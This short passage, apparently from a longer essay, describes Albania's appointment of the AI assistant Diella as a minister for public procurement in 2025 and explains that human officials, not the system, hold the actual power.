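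Albania is the reverse case, where an AI system has a title but people have the power. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. Diella has no vote in parliament and cannot dismiss the officials who operate it. Any real influence it gained over contracts would depend on how often those officials overruled its assessments, which cannot be inferred from its title.
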